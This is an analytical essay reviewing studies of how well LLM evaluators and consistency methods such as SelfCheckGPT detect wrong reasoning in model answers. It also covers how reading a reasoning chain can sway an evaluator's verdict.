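Three OpenAI models and thirteen models with openly available weights answered the questions. Bajpai and colleagues limited the open-weight models to a few tokens, enough for the letter of an answer, so the fact-check results cover only reasoning passages from the OpenAI models.

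GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate of the three, with 75.0% on closed questions and 43.2% on open ones. Versions of Meta's Llama-3-70B did better on both, with 78.0% on closed questions and 58.2% on open ones. GPT-4 Turbo's percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of answers:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 382 | 128 | 510 |
| Open | 100 | 132 | 232 |
| All | 482 | 260 | 742 |

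About 65% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers were right. Slightly more than half of the wrong ones were to open questions, where it answered yes or no instead of answering that it did not know.

### The fact-check scores

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave high scores to passages from all three generators, and often gave a 5 to the majority of the wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo rated only its own passages, and gave a 5 to a larger share of the wrong ones than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The appendix also lists text-davinci-003 as an evaluator, but the results include no scores from it. Bajpai and colleagues concluded that neither evaluator could tell right passages from wrong ones. Although the direction of this result is clear, its size is unclear because they charted the shares at each score without giving percentages in the text, and did not calculate an AUROC.

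The result matters most to someone who treats a rating of 5 as a sign that the answer is right. If an evaluator gives 5s to right and wrong passages at the same rate, a GPT-4 Turbo passage rated 5 has a 65% chance of being right, the same as before the rating.

A lack of knowledge probably explains some of the high scores GPT-3.5 Turbo gave. It was less accurate than GPT-4 Turbo on the closed questions, so it would have answered more than a quarter of them wrongly. Such an evaluator can still notice a false supporting statement, but it has little chance of catching a subtle mistake about, say, complexity theory.

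Bajpai and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4 Turbo was worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo at telling right passages from wrong ones, which surprised them because GPT-4 Turbo was the stronger model. Its larger share of fives for wrong passages shows only that it was more lenient, and a more lenient model could still be better at telling the two apart. A proper comparison would also need the percentages for right passages.

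GPT-4 Turbo never rated passages by the other two models. The high scores it gave could come from general leniency or from favouring its own writing, and this experiment can't separate the two.

### Convincingness and information mismatch

The same evaluators also scored how convincing the passages were. GPT-3.5 Turbo again gave high scores to right and wrong passages from all three generators. GPT-4 Turbo gave its own passages a 5 more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, whether the passages were right or wrong. The pattern was the same whether or not the evaluator saw the answer.

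For the information-mismatch score, the evaluator rated how far a generator's main passage disagreed with another passage that the same generator had written for the same question. A high score meant more disagreement, whereas on the other scales a high score was good. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fairly high mismatch scores to all three generators, though lower ones to its own passages. GPT-4 Turbo gave its own passages very low scores, often 1, whether they were right or wrong.

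Bajpai and colleagues count these low scores as another failure by GPT-4 Turbo, but the scores may be accurate, because two passages can agree with each other and both be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo's answers also varied less from one attempt to the next than those of any other model in the study, so its passages may have agreed. However, the two evaluators gave quite different mismatch scores to GPT-4 Turbo's passages, so at least one of them probably judged mismatch badly. It is hard to tell which, because no human scored mismatch.

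### SelfCheckGPT

The study also tried a method that compares repeated answers instead of relying on an evaluator's knowledge. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) proposed it in *SelfCheckGPT* as a way to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up. They reasoned that a model will repeat a fact it has learned each time it answers, while details it makes up will tend to change from one answer to the next. For example, a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" will give "footballer" a high probability. If the name is John Smith, no profession will be much more probable than the others.

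The method has four steps:

1. The generator writes a main passage at a temperature of 0.
2. It answers the same prompt several more times at a temperature of 1, so that the passages can differ. Manakul and colleagues used 20 of these samples and Bajpai and colleagues used 10.
3. A program compares each sentence of the main passage with every sample and gives the sentence a score, usually from 0 (consistent with the samples) to 1 (inconsistent).
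4. The average over all the sentences is the score for the passage.

There are several ways to make the comparison, and Bajpai and colleagues tried three of them. In the simplest to explain, GPT-3.5 Turbo read a sentence and a sample and answered whether the sample supported the sentence. With N samples,

score = (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>N</sub>) / N

where x is 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0.5 for any other reply. Suppose the main passage gives the depth of Lake Tanganyika as 1,200 metres. If three of ten samples support this figure and seven do not, the sentence scores 0.7, a warning that the model made the figure up. But if the model has learned the wrong depth and repeats it in all ten samples, the sentence scores 0.

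The other two comparisons scored sentences without asking a chatbot. One used a classifier trained to recognise contradictions, and averaged the probability that each sample contradicted the sentence. The other turned sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how close each sentence was to its nearest match in each sample. This measure is imprecise because "Baikal is deeper than Tanganyika" and "Tanganyika is deeper than Baikal" use the same words and would probably get similar embeddings.

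In the original test of SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had text-davinci-003 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mainly about individual people. Human annotators judged only 27.0% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. SelfCheckGPT found the inaccurate ones considerably better than methods based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Researchers still use it for comparison. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) includes a version that measures how well the wording of the main answer matches the sampled answers.

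On SCiPS-QA it found no conclusive evidence of hallucination, even though the models made many mistakes. One likely reason is that the models repeated the same mistakes across samples. When a model invents a stranger's date of birth, its samples will rarely agree because there are many possible dates, but a model with a misconception about physics can repeat it every time. When Bajpai and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's sampled answers instead of its main one, its accuracy hardly changed (from 75.0% to 75.4% on closed questions, and from 43.2% to 43.6% on open ones), which is consistent with the model mostly repeating its errors.

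The statistics reported for this part of the study contradict each other. Bajpai and colleagues used Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, on the three generators' mean scores under the embedding method. The main text reports no significant difference between any two models, but the results table shows a significant difference in all six tests (three pairs of models, each with two sets of embeddings), with a largest p-value of 0.0037. The appendix text agrees with the table, so the statement in the main text is probably a mistake.

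If the table is correct, GPT-3.5 Turbo's passages had the lowest hallucination scores on average, followed by GPT-4 Turbo's and then text-davinci-003's. GPT-4 Turbo gave the most right answers, so these scores did not rank the models by accuracy. The contradiction method rated text-davinci-003 clearly worst but did not distinguish between the other two models.

These tests all compare one generator with another. Testing whether SelfCheckGPT detects wrong reasoning would require comparing its scores for right and wrong passages by the same generator. The evidence that it failed on SCiPS-QA is therefore indirect. Many answers were wrong, but the scores barely reflected this.

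### The human raters

Bajpai and colleagues also asked people to rate 120 of GPT-4 Turbo's passages, 30 in each of four subjects. Each subject had two raters, who used the same 1-to-5 convincingness prompts as the models, with and without the answer.

Human raters separated right passages from wrong ones better than the models did. They consistently scored right passages higher, usually giving them a 5, though some got as low as a 3 when the answer was hidden. But they also gave many wrong passages more than 3. They judged wrong passages more accurately when they could see the answer, perhaps because it revealed cases where GPT-4 Turbo had reasoned correctly and then chosen the wrong option. The overall spread of their scores was closer to GPT-3.5 Turbo's than to GPT-4 Turbo's.

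It is less certain how badly the wrong passages misled people. The results section refers to "a considerable fraction" of wrong passages with scores above 3, but the discussion refers to high ratings for "a significant majority" of wrong answers. The sample was also small. If 35% of the 120 passages were wrong, as in the full dataset, that is only about 42 passages, or ten or eleven per subject. A percentage based on 42 passages has a margin of error of up to about 15 points. The raters were not highly experienced in the subjects, so specialists might have done better.

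A bigger problem for the fact-check result is that these people rated how convincing the passages were. Readers can find a passage unconvincing because it is dull or badly organised, even if every statement in it is true, and can be convinced by a fluent passage that contains a false statement. Nobody rated the passages for factual accuracy, so there is no human baseline for the fact-check score. Experts might also have given many of the "wrong" passages a 5 for factual accuracy, and for some that could have been the correct score.

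### Wrong answers and false statements

A passage counted as right or wrong based only on its final answer, so some of the "wrong" passages may have contained no false statements. This is most likely for the open questions. For example, a generator asked whether the universe is infinite might write that measurements are consistent with flat space, that the simplest kind of flat universe is infinite, and that the answer is therefore yes. Both supporting statements are true, but the answer counts as wrong because nobody knows whether the universe is infinite. An evaluator that is given only the passage and rates it 5 for factual accuracy may be following the prompt correctly.

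Some closed questions raise the same difficulty, because a generator that answers "I do not know" is marked wrong even if it has written nothing false.

The labels can also be too generous, because a generator with only two definite options can reach the right answer by luck and support it with false statements. If GPT-4 Turbo had guessed at random between yes and no whenever it did not know the answer to a closed question, about half of its guesses would have been right. Its 128 wrong answers would then imply about 128 lucky ones, a third of its right answers to closed questions. This is probably an overestimate, because some of its mistakes must have been misconceptions instead of guesses.

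The table shows how much the labels could matter. It gives the results a hypothetical perfect fact-checker would get on GPT-4 Turbo's 742 passages under different assumptions. This fact-checker gives a 5 to every passage with only true statements and a 1 to every other passage.

| Assumption about the passages | Right passages given a 5 | Wrong passages given a 5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong passages contain a false statement, and no right ones do | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
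| The same, except that wrong passages on open questions contain only true statements | 100% | 51% | 0.75 |
| The same again, but 128 right answers to closed questions were lucky guesses supported by false statements | 73% | 51% | 0.61 |

If every wrong answer to an open question were supported only by true statements, even the perfect fact-checker would give a 5 to most of the wrong passages. Including the lucky guesses as well would lower its AUROC to 0.61, only slightly better than the invented evaluator's 0.58. These assumptions are deliberately extreme. Some passages on open questions surely contained false statements, such as a claim that someone had proved a conjecture that is still open.

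Even under the calculation's harshest assumptions, a perfect fact-checker would give a 5 to noticeably more right passages than wrong ones. Bajpai and colleagues saw no usable separation in their GPT evaluators' scores, so the evaluators probably missed many false statements. The experiment can't show how many, because some of the fives they gave to wrong passages may have been deserved.

Separate results for the closed questions would have been more informative. If every wrong passage on those questions contained a false statement, a perfect fact-checker would have an AUROC of about 0.83 on them, even if 128 of the right answers were lucky guesses. A score near 0.5 would therefore have been much stronger evidence that the evaluators could not recognise false statements.

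## Can wrong reasoning consist of true statements?

Wrong reasoning can consist of true statements. The passage that argued from Lake Tanganyika's length to its depth reached a wrong answer from a true premise. Another passage understated Tanganyika's depth but still reached the right answer. Passages of both kinds limit how well fact-check ratings can separate correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning, however good the evaluator is.

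### The ceiling for a perfect fact-checker

Let q be the share of wrong-answer passages that contain no false statement, and let r be the share of right-answer passages that contain at least one. A perfect fact-checker passes every passage that has no false statement and fails the rest. A tester who picks one right-answer passage and one wrong-answer passage at random can get four results:

| Right-answer passage | Wrong-answer passage | Probability | Counts towards AUROC as |
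|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | (1 − r)(1 − q) | 1 |
| Passes | Passes | (1 − r)q | ½ |
| Fails | Fails | r(1 − q) | ½ |
| Fails | Passes | rq | 0 |

Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives

AUROC = (1 − r)(1 − q) + ½(1 − r)q + ½r(1 − q) = 1 − (q + r)/2

If q is 0.4 and r is 0.1, the right-answer passage scores higher in 54% of the pairs, ties in 42% and scores lower in 4%, so AUROC is 0.75. More knowledge can't raise this figure, because the evaluator already judges every statement correctly.

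The formula assumes a pass/fail check. An evaluator that uses the whole 1-to-5 scale could score a passage with five false statements lower than a passage with one, which would break ties between failing passages. Those ties make up only 6% of the pairs in the example, so AUROC would stay between 0.72 and 0.78. Another 36% of the pairs are ties between two passages with no false statements, which a checker that looks only for false statements cannot separate.

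The formula also assumes that the tester labels passages by their final answers, as Bajpai and colleagues did with their science questions, and that the evaluator doesn't check the final answer. If it did, every passage that stated a false answer would fail and q would fall to 0.

### Errors of fact and errors of logic in REVEAL

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset that separates factual errors from logical errors in each step of reasoning. The questions come from four collections: general-knowledge yes/no questions, trivia that combines two facts, yes/no questions about sport, and estimates such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three language models, all from before 2024, wrote the reasoning passages. The main part of REVEAL has 704 questions, 1,002 passages and 3,360 steps.

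Annotators first decided whether each step was relevant to the question and whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference from earlier steps, or did both. They compared the claim in each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and recorded whether the paragraphs fully supported it, partly supported it, contradicted it, or neither supported nor contradicted it. They also judged whether each inference followed from the earlier steps. Five people labelled every passage for each task.

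The annotators who judged the logic had to assume that all the facts were true. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is far too high, but the conclusion follows from the two numbers, so the inference counts as correct. A good fact-checker would catch this passage, because its wrong answer comes entirely from a false statement.

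Errors like this seem to be more common in REVEAL than errors of logic:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Relevant steps, out of all steps | 98.6% |
| Correct inferences, out of all inferences | 87.5% |
| Factual steps with full support from Wikipedia | 43.8% |
| Passages with at least one factual step that lacked full support | 77.3% |
| Passages with at least one incorrect inference | 18.5% |

Of the 1,002 passages, 200 had full support for every fact and no incorrect inference. About 775 had a factual step without full support, which leaves roughly 27 whose only fault was an incorrect inference. If only the 200 passages counted as right, r would be 0 by definition and q would be 27/802, or about 0.03. A checker that judged support perfectly would then have an AUROC of 0.98.

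That figure is too optimistic for a checker that rates only truth, because a statement can be true even if the retrieved paragraphs don't support it. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that only 19 were false. Most of the others needed background knowledge that the paragraphs left out, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. Suppose, as a rough guess, that only half of the passages with an unsupported step contain a false statement, and that this share is the same for passages with and without an incorrect inference. Then about 106 of the 494 faulty passages would contain an incorrect inference but no false statements, q would be about 0.21, and the ceiling would fall to 0.89.

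Jacovi and colleagues judged whether a passage justified its answer, so neither figure is an upper limit for a test that labels passages by their final answers. The labels are also less certain than the percentages suggest. Annotators agreed only moderately, and the main dataset excludes the 18% of passages they disagreed about most. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic.

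### False premises in legal reasoning

A study of legal reasoning comes closer to measuring q and r, because it records whether each passage's premises were sound and whether its conclusion was right. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) used 175 multiple-choice questions from a textbook on American civil procedure. Each question came with the relevant law, so the models didn't have to recall it. Four student annotators, guided by the textbook's explanations, checked the reasoning of four models on 30 of the questions.

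The next table shows q and r calculated from their counts, with any premise the annotators faulted counted as a false statement. The counts for GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral-7B add up to 29 conclusions instead of 30, so the shares are slightly uncertain.

| Generator | Wrong conclusions without a false premise (q) | Right conclusions with a false premise (r) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 of 12 | 1 of 17 | 0.93 |
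| Mistral-7B | 3 of 21 | 2 of 8 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 of 21 | 2 of 9 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 of 16 | 4 of 14 | 0.76 |

On this reading, fact-checking looks promising. GPT-4 Turbo drew 11 of its 12 wrong conclusions from false premises, and the ceiling is above 0.75 for every model.

A fact-checker would often accept what Mishra and colleagues count as a "false premise". They sorted faulty premises into factual hallucinations, which contradict the material in the question or have no basis in it, misinterpretations of the law or the situation, and irrelevant statements. A misinterpretation may apply a rule incompletely or ignore part of the context. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 148 premises, of which 25 contained misinterpretations and none contained a factual hallucination. Across all four models, the annotators found 115 misinterpretations and 8 factual hallucinations. A checker that caught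 only the hallucinations would pass every GPT-4 Turbo passage, so its AUROC on those passages would be 0.5.

The ceiling for GPT-4 Turbo is therefore from 0.5 to 0.93, depending on whether misreading a legal rule counts as a false statement. A checker that knew the law well would catch some misinterpretations, such as a misstated rule. It would have more trouble with an omitted exception, because there would be no sentence to mark as false. Mishra and colleagues note that finding a misinterpretation requires the expert's explanation, while finding a factual hallucination requires only the question.

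### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Estimates of r also depend on who does the checking. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o grade all 175 questions using the expert answers. By this grading, GPT-4 Turbo gave the right answer 72.5% of the time, but only 41.7% of its passages had both a right answer and no errors. That would make r about 0.42, compared with 1 in 17 in the hand-checked sample. Mishra and colleagues concluded that models often reach the right answer through superficial patterns instead of real reasoning.

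Mistakes by GPT-4o could explain much of the difference. In the hand-checked sample, GPT-4o reported errors in 16 of the 120 GPT-4 Turbo premises that the annotators considered sound. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an average of 4.6 premises per passage, so if these mistakes were independent, about half of its flawless passages would have at least one premise wrongly marked as an error. In the sample, GPT-4o also mislabelled the conclusions of 4 of the 16 flawless passages.

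One published example concerns Marla, who has moved to Denver for a two-year course and may or may not stay afterwards. Under the legal test, she is domiciled in Colorado if she lives there and intends to remain indefinitely, and having no definite plan to leave satisfies the intent requirement. The generator described her intent as "somewhat ambiguous" and correctly concluded that she was domiciled in Colorado. GPT-4o marked the description as a misinterpretation, though Mishra and colleagues also call her plans ambiguous.

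Genuine errors in right-answer passages are often harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) includes an analysis of 24 passages that had a correct final answer but contained a reasoning error:

- In eight, the error was in a line of thought that the model was only exploring, or the model repaired it before concluding.
- In seven, the error was in a supplementary claim.
- In seven, it was a numerical or algebraic mistake too small to change the conclusion.
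- In two, the argument for the answer really failed.

A strict fact-checker might still fail many of the other 22, since one false sentence is enough. An evaluator that ignored errors that don't affect the conclusion would predict the answer better, but it would be judging the argument as well as the facts.

True statements can also support a right answer badly. One question in the same analysis was whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is put on the bridge. The model answered "down" and gave as its reason that the amplitude of the resonance decreases. The answer was right, but only because the added mass also lowers the frequency. If the claim about amplitude is true, a passage like this doesn't reduce a fact-checker's AUROC. The tester counts it as right and the checker passes it, so the checker gets credit for accepting a bad argument.

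The format of a question affects how often a model is right by luck. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), models sometimes guessed correctly on true/false questions and then wrote faulty reasoning. On one set of these questions, about 96% of Gemma's outputs with any fault in the reasoning or the answer had a correct answer but faulty reasoning. The 96% isn't an estimate of r, because it excludes outputs where both the reasoning and the answer were correct.

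Yes/no questions are also likely to be a harder test for a fact-check rating than questions with many possible answers, because a random guess is more likely to be right. The estimate of 128 lucky answers for GPT-4 Turbo's closed science questions is based on random guesses between yes and no. With four options, 128 wrong answers would imply only about 43 lucky ones. If the model still had 382 right answers, and supported all its lucky and wrong answers with false statements, r would fall from 0.34 to 0.11 and the ceiling would rise from 0.83 to 0.94.

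### Reasoning that supports a different answer

A passage with a wrong answer can also be free of false statements because the model that wrote it reasoned correctly and then picked the wrong option. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's answer doesn't match its reasoning. They collected about 65,000 passages in which six models answered multiple-choice questions in six languages on subjects such as history and geography. They removed the final answer from each passage and had another model, Llama-4-Scout, choose the option that the remaining text supported.

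| Language | Mismatch when the answer was wrong | Mismatch when the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3.4–12.9% | 0.6–2.0% |
| Korean | 18.0–28.1% | 6.3–8.9% |

The ranges cover the six models. Even if every mismatched passage in English contained only true statements, they would add at most 0.13 to q. When these models answered wrongly in English, their reasoning usually supported the wrong answer, so the error was in the reasoning.

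The rates exclude reasoning that supports no answer, because Ovalle and colleagues dropped passages for which Llama-4-Scout chose no option. The model's choice matched the human consensus in only 62.5% of the 24 passages used to validate it. Ovalle and colleagues also translated the Korean passages into English before judging them, so translation errors may partly explain the higher rates.

They also sorted the reasoning errors by type. Unsupported claims and ambiguous facts each made up a little under a quarter of the errors, and unjustified leaps made up 18%. An ambiguous statement is often too vague to be false. When asked about the share of the world's population living in poorer countries in 1997, the model wrote that India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan belonged to this group, that their share was considerable, and that it could be 40% or 55%. A fact-checker would find little to object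 to in this passage, even though it never settles on an answer.

### Where a fact-check rating should work best

Much of this evidence supports fact-checking. In REVEAL, passages with a factual step that lacked full support were four times as common as passages with an incorrect inference. In the legal study, 59 of the 70 wrong conclusions that people checked followed from faulty premises. A false statement is therefore a useful warning in at least some subjects, though the absence of one is only weak evidence that the reasoning is correct.

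*Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning passages can reveal a wrong answer, using questions from several subjects. Its benchmark, R2PE, contains about 38,300 cases from eight datasets and a range of older models. In each case a model answers a question five times, the most common answer becomes its final answer, and the task is to predict whether that answer is wrong.

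The simplest prediction counts how many of the five answers agree. Xu and colleagues added a measure of whether the passages agree as well. For each sentence in one passage, a program finds the sentence in another passage that supports it best, and scores the match as the probability of support minus the probability of contradiction. The score for the pair of passages is that of the worst-matched sentence. If P is the average over all pairs and n is the number of matching answers out of five, then

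score = ½ × [(2n − 5)/5 + P]

A score below 0 predicts a wrong answer, with a higher cut-off for yes/no and multiple-choice questions. For example, GPT-4 was asked the nationality of an actor who played a Russian hostage taker in the film *Hostage for a Day*. It answered "American" four times and "Canadian", the correct answer, once. Agreement among the answers contributes +0.6, so the method predicts an error only if P is below −0.6. The method did predict an error here, because the passages contained conflicting information about the actor.

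Adding the passages raised F1 for detecting wrong answers by 5.1 points on average. The gain varied with the type of question:

| Dataset | Type of question | Average gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihop | Trivia combining several facts | 9.8 |
| HotpotQA | Trivia combining several facts | 7.0 |
| Physics | Multiple-choice physics | 6.6 |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no general knowledge | 4.5 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 4.2 |
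| FEVER | True or false claims | 3.7 |
| MATH | Harder maths | 3.5 |
| Play | Dialogue from plays | 2.3 |

The method never compares a passage with outside facts, so these gains measure consistency rather than factual accuracy. Consistency still gives some information about accuracy, because two passages that contradict each other can't both be entirely true. The large gains on trivia fit the idea that wrong answers there often come from false statements. The evidence for a difference between subjects is weaker. The physics average depends heavily on one model and would be 3.4 without it, and FEVER shows a small gain even though it is about factual claims. Trivia questions also have free-form answers, which may explain their large gains as much as the subject does.

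Xu and colleagues found that on HotpotQA, with GPT-4's passages, the method caught 68 wrong answers that counting had missed but also rejected 53 right answers that counting had accepted. Only 14 of those 53 had passages that actually conflicted. Most of the others involved extra correct information or errors by the program that compared the sentences.

A fact-check rating should work best on trivia, where a wrong answer usually involves a wrong name, date or place. Lee and Hockenmaier note that retrieval-based checkers can easily verify such facts, while subtle common-sense knowledge remains hard to check. The rating would probably work moderately well on general-knowledge questions that need more inference. *SR-FoT* (2025) analyses errors by GPT-3.5 Turbo when it had to state a general rule, apply it to a particular fact and draw a conclusion. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions,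 most errors came from extracting the particular facts from the question. On StrategyQA and BoolQ, two sets of yes/no questions, the final inference was one of the two main sources of error.

In maths and engineering, whether a factual-accuracy rating detects wrong reasoning depends on whether the evaluator treats arithmetic as fact. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, reports that calculation slips were the most common cause of wrong answers for all four models whose errors it classified. An evaluator could catch these slips by recalculating every line, but would miss them if it checked only statements about the world.

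Some wrong answers in these subjects contain no false statement even by the broader definition. Five of the models tested on EngTrace gave 126 incorrect answers, of which 38 were within 0.2% of the target but did not have the digits the question required. *KMMMU* (2026), a paper about a set of Korean exam questions with images, examines 25 maths and statistics questions on which extended reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 18 of them, the main problem was that the model stopped before completing its answer, often after a plausible start.

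## Does seeing the reasoning help an evaluator or mislead it?

Reading a generator's reasoning can help an evaluator catch a mistake it would miss from the answer alone, but it can also make a wrong answer sound right. An ideal evaluator would ignore unhelpful reasoning, so seeing it would never make its verdicts worse. The evaluators in Bajpai and colleagues' experiment always saw the reasoning, so the experiment couldn't measure its effect. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured this effect in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by having models judge the same answers with and without the reasoning.

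### The experiment

Tu and colleagues drew 500 questions at random from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (mostly single facts), HotpotQA (multi-fact trivia), GSM8K (school maths) and MATH-500 (competition maths). The generators were three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, and the larger DeepSeek-V3.1. Of the ten evaluators, the researchers classed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong, based on their size and their own accuracy on the questions, and the other seven as weak.

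The evaluator was prompted to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. "Certain" counted as accepting the answer and "uncertain" as rejecting it, so a rejection could mean that the evaluator had found a mistake or only that it had doubts. Because the evaluators judged the answer rather than the factual accuracy of the passage, the results apply to fact-check ratings only indirectly, as evidence of how far a reasoning passage can sway an evaluator.

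One question was who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is. The accepted answer is Lisa Stelly, but Qwen3-8B answered Amanda Kessel. Its reasoning put the song on the wrong album, then described Kessel as a fan with a connection to the band. The rest of the story was consistent with these mistakes, and weak evaluators accepted it. Reasoning can also contain useful clues. When asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B wrote that some sources might give 1957, the accepted answer, before it settled on 1958.

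### What the published figures mean

Tu and colleagues report two kinds of error. They describe "overconfidence" as the proportion of incorrect answers that the evaluator accepts, and "conservativeness" as the proportion of correct answers that it rejects. But in their tables, these two figures and the share of correct verdicts add up to 100%, so both must be shares of all the answers. They convert to acceptance rates as follows:

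wrong answers accepted = overconfidence / (1 − accuracy)

right answers accepted = 1 − conservativeness / accuracy

Accuracy here is the share of the generator's answers that are right. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 23.2%, with 116 right answers and 384 wrong ones. When Qwen3-8B judged these answers without seeing the reasoning, its overconfidence was 38.2%. Dividing by 0.768, the share of answers that were wrong, gives 49.7%, so it accepted about half of the wrong answers. When it saw the reasoning, its overconfidence was 65.8%, so it accepted 86% of them.

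The next table gives the converted rates for eight of the ten evaluators. The gap is the difference between the two acceptance rates, which is Youden's J in percentage points. Each cell lists the figure without the reasoning, then the figure with it.

| Evaluator | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 90% → 97% | 13 → 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 35 → 10 |
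| Qwen3-32B | 75% → 80% | 95% → 94% | 20 → 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% → 74% | 94% → 94% | 36 → 19 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 56 → 28 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 58 → 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 46 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 62 → 48 |

All the weak evaluators accepted more wrong answers when they had the reasoning. With the reasoning, Qwen3-8B switched from rejecting to accepting on about 44% of the wrong answers, and from accepting to rejecting on about 8%.

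### Stricter or more discerning?

The strong evaluators accepted fewer wrong answers when they were shown the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 63.4% to 76.2%. Tu and colleagues take this as evidence that strong evaluators can use reasoning to improve their judgements.

Much of Claude's gain came from being stricter on a set of mostly wrong answers. It rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones, including almost half of the right ones, and the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers narrowed by 13 points. If half of the answers had been right and its acceptance rates had stayed the same, its agreement would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

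The prompt may explain part of this strictness. The generator's reasoning often includes doubts, such as "Maybe the answer is 1958. But I need to make sure." These doubts may lead an evaluator to reply "uncertain" even if it judges the answer to be probably right.

The case for DeepSeek-V3.1 is better, since its gap widened by 5 points. But there were only 116 right answers, so a change of this size could easily be chance, as could GPT-4o's loss of 4 points. The gap also depends partly on how strict an evaluator is. Signal detection theory has a measure, d′, that tries to remove this effect:

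d′ = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and higher values mean better discrimination. By this measure, none of the four models discriminated better with the reasoning. When they saw it, d′ fell from 1.88 to 1.59 for Claude, from 1.73 to 1.51 for GPT-4o, from 1.49 to 1.40 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 1.02 to 0.65 for Qwen3-8B. The calculation assumes that the evaluator's evidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, which nobody has checked here.

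Strictness did more harm on HotpotQA, where 26.6% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. When given the reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 7% of the wrong answers instead of 16%, but only 32% of the right ones instead of 62%. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 21% to 16% for wrong answers and from 79% to 62% for right ones. Claude's results on this dataset are unusable because its printed pass rates and overconfidence are identical to those of Llama-3.1-8B.

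School maths had the opposite problem, since Qwen3-8B answered 94% of GSM8K questions correctly. When it judged its own answers, it was right 75.2% of the time without the reasoning and 94.6% with it, but accepting every answer would have scored 94.0%. It accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers without the reasoning and 26 with it.

Tu and colleagues avoided the base-rate problem in one test by pairing 70 right answers with 70 wrong ones from MATH-500. Qwen3-14B accepted 24 of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 61 with it. GPT-4o's wrong acceptances rose from 1 to 6. Llama-3.1-8B, an exception among the weak evaluators, accepted slightly fewer wrong answers with the reasoning (49 instead of 52) and more right ones (68 instead of 56). Reasoning may help a weak evaluator more in maths, where it can check some of the steps without knowing obscure facts, but Qwen3-14B did much worse with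 the reasoning on the same test.

### Better generators, more convincing mistakes

These results all come from answers by Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the four generators. The next table shows GPT-4o's converted acceptance rates on Natural Questions for all four, again listing the rate without the reasoning first.

| Generator | Share of answers right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
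|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | 29% → 37% | 80% → 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 32% → 38% | 87% → 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% |

GPT-4o separated DeepSeek-V3.1's right and wrong answers very well when it saw only the answers. When it also saw the reasoning, it accepted nearly all the answers, right and wrong, and its agreement with the truth fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 63% of the wrong answers when it saw the reasoning, up from 12%, and 78% of the right ones, down from 92%. DeepSeek-V3.1, judging its own answers, accepted 94% of the wrong ones with the reasoning, up from 18% without it.

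Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. The rise across the four generators is consistent with this, but Tu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the reasoning. The jump between Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.1 is also much larger than the difference in accuracy. Something else about DeepSeek-V3.1's passages, such as how often they express doubt, could also be responsible.

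Lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain why GPT-4o accepted these answers. It identified most of them as doubtful when it saw only the answer, but accepted them after reading the reasoning. An evaluator that reads the reasoning could therefore get worse after a switch to a better generator.

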